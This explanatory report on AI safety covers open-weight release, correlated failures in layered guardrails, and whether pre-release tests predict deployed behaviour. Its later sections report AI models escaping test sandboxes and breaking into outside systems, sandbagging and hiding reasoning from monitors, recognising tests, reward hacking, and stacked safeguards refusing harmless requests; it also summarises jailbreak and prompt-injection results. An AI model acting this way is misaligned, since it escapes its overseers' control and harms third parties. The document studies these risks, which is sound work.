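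An open model can still reach the public with safeguards in place. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, based on a 2024 workshop with GitHub, assigns safeguards to each party involved. Companies that adapt a model can test it again and filter its content, sites that host models can remove those tailored to make abusive images, and application builders can add protections for their own use. If the tutoring company built on an open model, it could run a guard model such as Llama Guard, restrict the tutor's permissions and let teachers report problems, much as it would with a hosted model.

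This is a good answer to accidents and careless products but a poor one to deliberate misuse, because someone making abusive images at home also decides whether to run the filter. Partnership on AI concedes that licences forbidding harmful uses are hard to enforce and that, with so many parties involved, no one may take responsibility. On misuse, defenders of openness have to argue instead that a new open model often adds little to what criminals can already get.

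### Measuring what a release adds

That argument concerns marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could do with existing tools. Tse and colleagues accept that this is the right comparison but say most evaluations still don't make it systematically. Refusal rates don't measure marginal risk, since an attacker will remove the refusals, and a capability score alone doesn't show whether the same help was already available.

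A better test would start before publication, with a skilled team given a fixed budget to remove the model's safeguards and improve its dangerous abilities. Volunteers would then attempt harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network. One group would have the tools already available, including older open models and search engines, and a second would also have the altered model. A third would have a comparable hosted model with its protections on. If 5% of the first group and 6% of the second succeeded, the case for withholding the weights would be weak. If 30% of the second group succeeded but only 7% of the third, keeping the model hosted would prevent a good deal of harm.

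The comparison needs a baseline that doesn't change with every release. If each new open model raised the success rate by two percentage points over the previous one, every developer could truthfully say its own model added little, but after ten releases the rate would have risen by 20 points. Tse and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation. Testers could guard against it by also comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date.

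A companion experiment should measure the benefits in the same way, such as by counting how many flaws a hospital's security staff can find and repair with the open model and with a hosted one. Together, the two results could settle much of the factual dispute about a particular release, though people would still disagree about how much extra risk to accept to keep power out of a few companies' hands.

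## Whether several safeguards together are much stronger than one

A hosted model that no longer refuses harmful requests still has other safeguards around it. Their combined protection depends on how often they miss the same attacks.

People usually picture an organisation's protections as slices of Swiss cheese, a comparison that comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only when holes in all the slices line up. According to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations*, the holes include latent failures, such as a bad management decision or a flawed design, and active failures, which are mistakes by frontline workers. At the tutoring company, having nobody on duty at night would be a latent failure, and a reviewer dismissing a genuine alert would be an active one.

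*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that in Reason's model, the holes in the safeguards open and close at random and line up by chance. This suits hospitals, where giving a patient the wrong drug is an accident, but it suits jailbreaks less well because an attacker looks for a place where the holes line up and can use it again.

### From 0.2% to 5%

Suppose three safeguards miss 10%, 10% and 20% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

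0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three through a shared weakness, while each layer's own miss rate stays the same. Half of the first layer's misses then come from the shared weakness, so it misses only about 5.3% of the other attacks. The second layer does the same, and the third misses about 15.8% of them. The total is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053 × 0.158 ≈ 0.0504,

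or about 5%, which is 25 times as many attacks as before. A company that tested its layers one at a time would get identical results in both cases.

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed design for layered guardrails, gives the general rule. If a shared cause defeats every layer with probability γ, and the layers otherwise miss attacks independently at rates ε₁, ε₂ and so on, the stack's miss rate is at most

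γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × …

Adding more layers shrinks only the second term. In the example, the combined miss rate would stay at about 5% even with a fourth layer that had the same weakness, or with improvements to the first three against everything else. A developer that doesn't know how much the layers' weaknesses overlap can promise only that the stack misses no more than its best layer does, which is 10% here.

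Even 0.2% is a high rate if an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Hosts can close attackers' accounts, but this also works much better when layers fail independently. An attacker who loses the account after 30 attempts has about a 6% chance of success at 0.2% an attempt, and a 79% chance at 5%. Real attempts are rarely independent, because an attacker who finds a shared weakness will succeed nearly every time, and one who keeps rewording an approach that doesn't work may keep failing.

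### Why layers miss the same attacks

Safeguards often have a common origin. Eslamimehr notes that they may share training data, base models, policy categories and infrastructure. If a company uses one model both to take an action and to judge it, a message that misleads the model in the first role will probably mislead it in the second. Two classifiers trained mostly on English may both miss a threat in Telugu written with Latin letters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses this case to show why English miss rates can't simply be multiplied to estimate how often both classifiers would miss a threat in an Indian product.

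A gap in a written policy can have the same effect even when every layer works as intended. If the policy doesn't cover dieting advice for teenagers, the developer won't train the model to withhold it, and classifiers built from the same policy won't flag it. The pupil with an eating disorder then gets her calorie plan without anyone trying to bypass the safeguards.

Some cases are also hard for any safeguard to judge. Yang (2026) estimated in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess overlap between AI judges, depending on the measure. So replacing one judge with another of a different design may help less than a builder hopes.

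Finally, if a product reveals which layer blocked a request, an attacker can work on the layers one at a time. In the three-layer example, an attacker who could solve each layer separately and combine the solutions would need about 10 + 10 + 5 = 25 attempts on average, compared with 500 if every attempt had to beat all three at once. A product should therefore give the same reply whichever layer blocks a request.

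### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

The problem also arises within training. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques, ways of making a model behave as people intend. In its extreme example, ten techniques each fail one time in ten. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed together.

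The comparison covers two familiar methods, human feedback and AI feedback, and five less familiar ones. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the internal signals linked to concepts such as honesty. Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks into pieces for weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the combined work. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

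Dung and Mai asked whether each technique might fail under each of seven conditions. Question marks in the table indicate cases that they leave open or describe inconsistently.

| Technique | Safety costs too much | Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Model feigns good behaviour early in training | AI systems collude | Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Answers are hard to judge | Good behaviour fails to carry over |
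|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | ? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | ? | ? | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | ? | No | ? | No | No | No |

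The three cheapest techniques, in the top rows, have nearly the same weaknesses, so adding AI feedback to human feedback gives a developer less extra protection than might be expected from a second technique. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because the only weakness they clearly share is that good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new situations.

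Dung and Mai call this comparison exploratory, and it rests on reasoned judgements rather than measurements. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model, or that developers can combine it with representation engineering. Two techniques that might fail under the same condition also won't necessarily fail on the same request. The table is a reasonable guide to which combinations to test first, but it can't supply a value for γ.

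### What happened when researchers tested whole stacks

Yang measured the overlap directly, using 560 proposed agent actions that a safeguard should block. One layer was a set of 174 rules that matched patterns in the text of the action. The others were AI judges, which were language models that read the action and decided whether to allow it.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

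Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would do equally well. For layers with equal miss rates, this is the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of the individual one. The two judges are worth ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers, while the rules and a judge are worth roughly two. Misses also overlapped between judges from different companies. A pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek was worth about 1.26 layers when Yang counted a referral to a human as a miss.

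How well a layer scored alone was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Yang gave the rule layer extra rules for cloud services, which reduced its misses by a fifth. The new rules caught nothing extra when combined with any three of the judges, because those judges had already caught the same actions. A list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the actions when used alone, but it still caught a few that three judges had let through.

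Nobody was adapting attacks to these layers, so the figures are limited evidence of how well the layers would stop a determined adversary. Yang found no link between the rules' errors and the judges' errors in the main data, but could not establish that the two were independent.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected open model, and used attacks that adapt to the defence. One safeguard, a guard model, cut the success rate of their main attack from 74% to 3%. This left few successful attacks for the other six to stop, so Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the guard model and tested the other six together.

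Attacks on the six layers combined succeeded on 57% of the harmful requests. The natural forecast was 47%, the share of requests on which all six layers failed when attacked separately. The best single layer let through 65%, so adding the other five helped only modestly. In four two-layer stacks, the pair did no better than its stronger layer alone. The tests used old models and mostly simple defences, so the exact figures will not carry over to a current product. The gap between the forecast and the result is the more useful finding, and it also appeared on a second model with stronger refusal training.

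The guard model let through 3% of the first kind of attack but 19% of a second kind, which used a thirtieth of the computing budget. A stack that relies on one strong layer can therefore look robust until someone tries a different attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed also cite work by McKenzie and colleagues, who defeated a safeguard pipeline in 2026 by breaking its stages in sequence.

### Failures between companies

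A stack can also fail when every component works as intended. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical support chatbot for a company's employees. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. The system retrieves their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside AI service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. The chatbot's server passes a crisis plan to an open-weight model, which writes a reply suited to a crisis. The employer receives a formal report, although the employee was only having an ordinary bad week.

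Testing each component separately might reveal no fault in this chain, because the retrieval works and the model follows the plan it receives. The mistake grows as each component relies on the previous one's output without checking it. Different organisations may run the database, classifier and model, so perhaps none of them can see the whole chain.

One company's improvement can break another's safeguard. Suppose the tutoring company's server alerts a teacher whenever the model says "I can't help with that". The supplier then retrains the model to give safe partial answers instead of refusals. The supplier's safety scores rise, but the alerts stop, and the tutoring company may take that as a good sign. To catch the problem, the tutoring company would have to rerun its own tests of the whole product after every model change, and the supplier would have to announce each change.

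### Layers of different kinds

Yang's results support the usual response to these worries, which is to combine safeguards that work in different ways. For example, hidden text that fools both a model and a classifier cannot change what a database login permits, and a teacher who knows the pupil may notice something odd in a message that looks harmless to any software.

Darapaneni and colleagues point out that layers reinforce each other only where each can detect the attack. If someone uses innocent wording to ask a company's assistant for a document they have no right to see, every classifier will pass the request. Only a permission check on the document will help, so the company has one layer against this attack, however many it has installed. Different kinds of layers can also be weak in a new setting. Yang's rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection that dealt largely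 with cloud services, identity and software deployment, which the rules had not been written to cover.

A human reviewer differs most from the other layers, but what the reviewer can catch depends on their place in the sequence. Someone who sees only the messages a classifier has flagged can correct its false alarms but will never see what it missed. To catch misses, the reviewer also needs a random sample of unflagged conversations, or complaints that arrive by another route. Referring cases to a human also helps only if someone is there to review them. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a human would have stopped all 47, but 9.8% if nobody was there to read the referrals.

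Adding layers also adds false alarms, as with the tutor's five checks. The increase is smaller when the layers overlap, because they wrongly stop many of the same requests, but that overlap also makes them weaker against attacks. Layers of different kinds share fewer false alarms, so together they stop more legitimate requests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that combining the layers could cause even more refusals of harmless requests. On 100 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, at least one of the seven safeguards refused 60 when tested separately. The full stack refused those 60 and 23 more, because some layers altered the prompt or the model's instructions and together caused the extra refusals. Ordinary requests would be refused less often, but a tutor that answers questions about bleach and the murders in *Macbeth* gets many requests that resemble harmful ones.

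Human review adds delay as well. If 2,000 pupils each send 30 messages in an evening and a classifier flags 1%, reading the 600 flagged conversations at two minutes each takes 20 hours. The tutoring company should keep human approval for actions that are rare and hard to undo. An unusual email to a teacher can wait until morning, but a pupil who has just mixed two cleaning products needs an answer at once.

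### Measuring the overlap

Many stacks stop checking once one layer blocks a request, which saves computing but hides whether later layers would have caught it. To measure how much the layers overlap, a company needs to run every layer on the same set of known attacks and record each verdict separately. It should also run those attacks with no safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that four of their seven layers left the model's response unchanged on nearly all the attack prompts. Two layers that do nothing will agree perfectly, so their agreement is weak evidence that their designs share a flaw.

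The records should state what counts as a miss, including whether a referral to a human counts as one, and which version of each model answered. Yang requested one version of a judge and got another in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field in the log. Red-teamers should then attack the assembled product, because Alotaibi and Ahmed's forecast from separate tests was too optimistic. Red-teamers should repeat the attacks when the models or the users change.

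To be 95% confident that a stack's miss rate is no higher than 0.2%, a company would need to try about 1,500 varied attacks without a single success. Detecting a large shared weakness takes far fewer. If 5% of attacks get through, there is less than a 1% chance that 100 attacks would all be blocked, so the tutoring company's two programmers could learn something useful in a few days. They would have to choose the attacks carefully, though, because 100 attacks in English will not reveal a gap that all the layers share in Telugu.

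## Whether tests before release predict what happens afterwards

Suppose the tutoring company's programmers try 100 attacks and the tutor blocks them all. That result covers only one version of the product, tested over a few days with attacks the programmers thought of themselves, while pupils will use it for months. A passed test can mislead because the test differs from real use, because the model detects the test and behaves differently, or because the product changes afterwards. Testing before release can also come too late, if the model does harm during development.

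People who test AI models are cautious about their own results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, says it is "very difficult" to make sure that results are informative outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, called the situation "a mess" and said that each step from one model to a whole system, and then to several agents, adds more sources of variation.

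### One message or a whole conversation

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) acknowledges that a claim that one model is safer than another is only as reliable as the test behind it. The paper is a set of recommendations based on the company's own experience, and it criticises the common habits of counting refusals and testing with single prompts.

A model that refused every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, but *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan) quotes Anthropic's view that declining to engage with a person in crisis "is, itself, a failure".

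Tests that use single prompts miss harm that builds up gradually. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who seems to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question sounds kind, but together they amount to preparation for a romance scam. Anthropic therefore recommends having a second AI model play the user and reply to the tested model, so that the conversation can go differently each time. The tested model fails if any of its answers is inappropriate.

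Failing a whole conversation for one bad answer is a strict rule, and it raises failure rates even if the model doesn't get worse during the conversation. Suppose a model gives a bad answer to 2% of messages, and its errors are independent. It will fail 2% of single-prompt tests but about a third of 20-message conversations, because each conversation gives it 20 chances to fail.

*TAF-MED* (2026) suggests that extra chances to fail only partly explain why longer conversations produce more unsafe answers, because the rate per answer was also higher after the first. It tested eight models in 4,000 medical conversations, in which the user declared an intention to treat themselves and then asked follow-up questions. The models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of their first answers, 63.0% of their second and 53.1% of their third. When the first answer had been safe, follow-ups that presented the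 question as educational got an unsafe answer 75.5% of the time, compared with 21.5% for follow-ups about obtaining the drug. This is a problem for an AI tutor, since nearly all the questions it receives are educational.

Cisco (2026), the networking company, compared the two kinds of test on 15 closed models. It used about 30,000 single prompts and 1,456 conversations in which the attacker could adapt. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives the attackers' success rates, including these:

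| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Of the models listed, GPT-5.4 did best on single prompts and Nova Micro did worst. In conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 did best and Nova Micro came third. The two tests differed in their attack techniques as well as the number of messages, and developers have since released newer models. Cisco recommends adding protection outside the model, and it sells security products that work there.

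Such a gap does not appear in every comparison. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusals after a single exchange with refusals during longer agent tasks. Across eight models, the two rates differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points. The rate was higher in the longer tasks for four models and lower for the other four. The researchers caution that this was not a controlled comparison. Most of the extra turns in agent tasks probably come from tool use, which puts less pressure on a model than a person who keeps rewording a request.

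Single-prompt tests are also a rough guide to which of two models is safer, but a poor guide to how often either will fail. In *TAF-MED*, 24 of the 28 pairs of models stayed in the same order when the researchers ranked them by how often their initial safety collapsed. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) found a correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on single requests and in conversations, although one model fell from third place to eighth.

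### Testing something other than the product

Outside evaluators usually send their prompts through a programming interface, while most people use an app with its own instructions and filters. Anthropic advises developers not to test through the programming interface if they want to make a claim about a consumer chatbot.

In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published an unusually large study that tried to deal with this problem. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in a mental health crisis and 77 versions of leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude, which it used to make the simulated users more realistic. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also gave it special access to study how their apps differ from the interfaces that evaluators normally test. Newer models responded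 much better to people in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with stories and roleplay about suicide. The study measured what models wrote to simulated people, so it can't show how often real users get a bad answer.

For agents, a few lines of instructions can change the result more than the choice of model does. Anthropic's Siren test gives an agent a routine task in a deliberately weak sandbox and leaves something useful to the task outside it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), recent Claude models looked or reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of more than 1,700 scenarios, though they rarely misused what they found. When the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less. Neither figure predicts how often agents will do this after release, because Anthropic built the scenarios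 to be tempting and nobody knows how many application builders write such rules down.

### When the model recognises the test

Artificial scenarios contain clues that they are tests. For example, a fictional company may have only four employees, no old emails and a file of passwords in plain view. If a model detects these clues and behaves more carefully than usual, its score will overstate how safely it normally behaves. Researchers call the ability to detect a test "evaluation awareness".

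In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to measure how often a model mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Apollo found that a newer model, Astra, falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol but recognised tests substantially more often. It is hard to know how much of the better behaviour came from Astra recognising the tests.

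A model can notice a test without acting differently. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI tries to separate noticing a test from responding to it. "Metagaming" means reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and "oversight gaming" means acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result.

Evaluators can estimate the effect by reporting the runs in which the model mentions the test separately from those in which it doesn't. Suppose a model mentions the test in 400 of 1,000 runs and misbehaves in 1% of them, but misbehaves in 4% of the other 600. The overall rate is 2.8%. If real work resembles the runs in which the model doesn't mention the test, 4% is the better estimate of how often it will misbehave after release. The two groups may differ in other ways, so a stronger experiment would give the model the same task twice, once with the obvious clues that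 it is a test removed.

Both approaches rely on the model's written reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When the company pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a capability test, without the monitors noticing. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But sandbagging would make a dangerous model look weak, and evaluation awareness would make it look well behaved, so both would make its release more likely.

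Anthropic tries to make its tests harder for models to distinguish from real work. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes scenarios that start from real transcripts of the company's internal work and run on realistic computer systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

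### How to count a run in which the model cheats

Reward hacking also makes scores harder to interpret, because testers have to decide how to count runs in which the model cheated. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks but cheats on 20 of those 60. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success and 40% if it counts as failure. If the testers drop the 20 runs, the rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%.

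When METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had to decide how to count the runs in which the model had cheated. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those runs, and METR did not regard its figures as robust.

How to count runs that involved cheating depends on what the result will be used for. Someone worried about a capable attacker may want to count them as successes, since finding an unintended route is a useful skill for breaking into a network. A company that wants to give the model a week of honest programming work should count them as failures. A developer that publishes only one of the figures can make the model look stronger or weaker without changing the test, so it should publish all the figures and say how many runs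 involved cheating.

### The product a month later

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. On 22 September, according to the system card's change log, the company corrected Astra's scores on health questions because it had configured the earlier tests wrongly, and noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests. A week later it added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. These agents used the same model that OpenAI had tested for the launch, but an always-on agent has more opportunities to act than a chat that ends when the user closes the window.

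With new tools, a model can act on a mistake as well as state it, and with memory, it can carry the mistake into later conversations. If a pupil tells the tutor that her teacher has given it permission to write her essays, a tutor with memory might act on that for the rest of term. A test that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones would not reveal this.

Changing one setting may be enough to make test results from before release a poor guide to what happens afterwards. Cisco found that switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks in conversations from 88.30% to 43.47%. An application builder who switches reasoning off to save money therefore has a product that is much more vulnerable to these attacks, even though the model name is the same.

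Rerunning the tests after every change would catch some of this, but the people who use and attack the product change as well, and only monitoring after release can show what they are doing. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, the system asks Claude whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

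On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they exclude harmful conversations that both missed. The method also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. But it may share a weakness with the model it protects, because a jailbreak that leads Claude to treat a harmful request as innocent might also lead it to assess the conversation as innocent.

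Incident reports can reveal kinds of harm that nobody tested for. Zhang and colleagues mention a campaign that Anthropic disrupted and reported in late 2025, in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations. The model did most of the work on its own. But such reports are poor evidence of how common a problem is, because they cover only the attacks that the company detected, and the number of targets in one campaign can't be turned into a failure rate.

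### Harm before the release decision

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Astra was not involved, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, so even perfect launch tests for Astra would not have prevented the break-in.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had reached the internet during tests that involved outside companies' environments, and had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, which weren't customers and hadn't agreed to take part. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California, which has sued OpenAI, alleges that the Hugging Face break-in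 was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. No court has ruled on that claim.

Preventing such incidents can make tests less informative. Anthropic has temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access, and monitors the remaining web-search tests as they run. That is sensible, but an agent without the internet is less like the one customers will use, and a simulated internet gives the agent more clues that it is being tested. Developers could begin with closed tests and allow more realistic ones only after a model has done well, which is roughly what OpenAI now does.

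### OpenAI's three stages

In a post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI described how it manages risk from training to public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the company judges whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and reach at that stage. The table summarises the stages, and its details of internal use come from IT之家.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What it can reach | Where OpenAI puts most weight |
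|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers who train and test it | Closed environments, with no live internet during training | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for practical work | More of the internet, company messages, code and internal systems | Alignment, controls around the model and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Whatever customers connect | Alignment and controls around the model |

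Early in training, OpenAI has little evidence of how a model will behave, so it limits what the model can affect. It needs more confidence in the model itself by the time employees use it as a coding assistant, because the same limits would make the assistant useless. Monitoring continues in most settings at every stage.

Internal use also lets the company see how the model handles real tasks before release. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests before any internal use, then restricted access for a time before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. Internal use should reveal accidents in ordinary office work. It is much less likely to reveal what happens when a lonely 15-year-old talks to the model every night, because OpenAI's employees are adults at work.

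OpenAI has some evidence that its new monitoring would help. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July attack with the monitoring in place. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew how the attack had gone when it ran the replay, so the result may overstate how well the system would detect a new one.

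The incident in training on 20 September was a fairer trial. The monitoring system flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The monitoring worked, but the model had still got through a barrier that OpenAI had strengthened since July.

### What imperfect tests have caught

Defenders of testing can reply that a test can be useful without predicting a failure rate. A jailbreak that red-teamers find is real even if customers never discover it, and the developer can fix it before launch. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. Anthropic used the Siren results to adjust the part of Claude Code that checks an agent's commands before they run.

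Good tests can also include situations that the developer didn't train for. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests of Astra, half the prompts came from an attacking model whose prompts OpenAI had kept out of the training data. OpenAI also used attackers who could adapt over several messages, and counted Astra as successful only if it withstood every attempt, up to a set limit. Astra did better than earlier models on both kinds of test. These results are reasonable evidence of progress, and much stronger evidence than results on attacks the model has already seen.

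The reply is a good argument against abandoning testing, but it supports a narrower claim than developers sometimes want to make. One serious failure proves that a model can fail in that way, but a thousand passes show much less if the model recognised the test or the product later gained a memory feature. The passes also don't show how often real users will see a failure.

OpenAI's Production Benchmarks use difficult examples drawn from real conversations, and the company warns that the error rates don't represent average use. The benchmarks can show that Astra handles hard cases better than Sol, but they don't provide a prediction that can be checked against what happens after release.

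### A record of forecasts and outcomes

Developers would have to make forecasts before release to show how well their tests predict behaviour afterwards. A developer could give an outside body a forecast for each finished product, with its filters and instructions in place. For example, it might predict that an agent will exceed its permissions in 5 to 20 of every 10,000 real tasks. A month after release, independent evaluators would check a random sample of 10,000 tasks, using a definition of a violation written down in advance. The forecast would be right if they found 12 violations and wrong if they found 60, even if the product had scored well in tests at launch.

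The forecasts should also beat a simple guess, such as the rate observed for the previous model. If they don't, the new tests have added little to what the developer already knew. If developers at several companies gave ranges they were 90% sure of for 20 releases, about 18 of the outcomes should fall within those ranges. A much lower number would support the sceptics.

The record would need to show why a forecast failed. If a developer logged every product change and reran the original tests after each one, evaluators could tell whether the product had changed or the tests had been unrepresentative from the start. They could look for evaluation awareness by turning a sample of real tasks into tests and comparing the model's behaviour on the tests with its behaviour on the original tasks.

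If a company withholds a model that fails its tests, nobody learns whether the model would have harmed the public. A record of released models alone would therefore leave out the cases where testing may have been most useful. Companies could partly fill this gap by deploying models internally and comparing forecasts with outcomes among their own staff, even for models they later drop.

Some of the access this requires now exists. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. ITPro reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run. To check forecasts, evaluators would also need samples of real use, with names and personal details removed.

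Sampling won't work for the rarest harms. If a model helped with a serious attack once in ten million conversations, a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain no example. Evaluators would have to count near misses instead, such as attempts that a classifier stopped at the last moment, and check whether these were more or less common than the developer predicted.

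## Who should bear the duty: model developers, application builders or both

A developer that gives outsiders forecasts to check takes a risk that its competitors can avoid, so few developers will do it unless a law or a large customer requires it. Without a similar requirement, the tutoring company is unlikely to do routine work such as rerunning its tests whenever the supplier changes the model. Legislators who want to impose these requirements have to decide whether to bind developers, application builders or both. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026).

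### Uses, models, companies or roles

The simplest proposal is to regulate what people do with AI and leave its development alone. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, compares AI to a hammer. Someone who injures a person with a hammer can be held liable in court, and lawmakers don't write a separate law on how to make hammers. On this view, rules on development would burden start-ups without making it easier to punish a fraudster.

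The comparison works well for phishing, where the criminal supplies the harmful part, but poorly for the Hugging Face break-in, which involved no customer or use to regulate.

Supporters of regulating models want to put the cost of compliance on a few developers, so that everyone else can use the technology freely. The best-known American attempt was California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says the bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to write safety plans against disasters such as mass casualties, and take reasonable care to prevent them.

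Ball and Ramakrishnan object mainly to the threshold. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold but could beat many frontier models at maths and coding because OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering. Counting the calculations is also hard, because a law would have to settle whether to include failed training runs and the computing used to produce artificial training data. Each state could settle these questions differently, and developers would have a reason to stay just under the threshold.

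Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers as companies instead. The law would apply to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing, whatever models it builds. They count only five to ten such companies in the United States. The law could then cover risks that no test of a single model would reveal, such as an employee sabotaging the company's internal safety systems. They think that for now it should mainly give the public and the government better evidence about the risks. It would miss a small company that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model. They don't propose it as the only form of AI regulation, and it would not apply to the tutoring company.

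The remaining position divides duties by role. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, by BSA, a trade association for business software companies, bases the division on what each party knows. It distinguishes the model developer, the integrator and the deployer. An integrator, such as the tutoring company, knows what it changed, and a deployer, such as a school that gives the tutor to its pupils, sees what happens in practice and hears the complaints. Privacy laws already make a similar distinction between a company that decides why to collect personal data and one that processes the data on its instructions.

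The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, recommends that each component have exactly one accountable party. In its example, a prompt injection makes a customer service chatbot reveal personal data. The model provider is accountable for how easily hidden instructions can manipulate the model, and for documenting that weakness. The cloud platform is accountable for keeping each customer's data separate. The application developer is accountable for the filters and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data, and the organisation using the chatbot is accountable for deciding which data it could reach.

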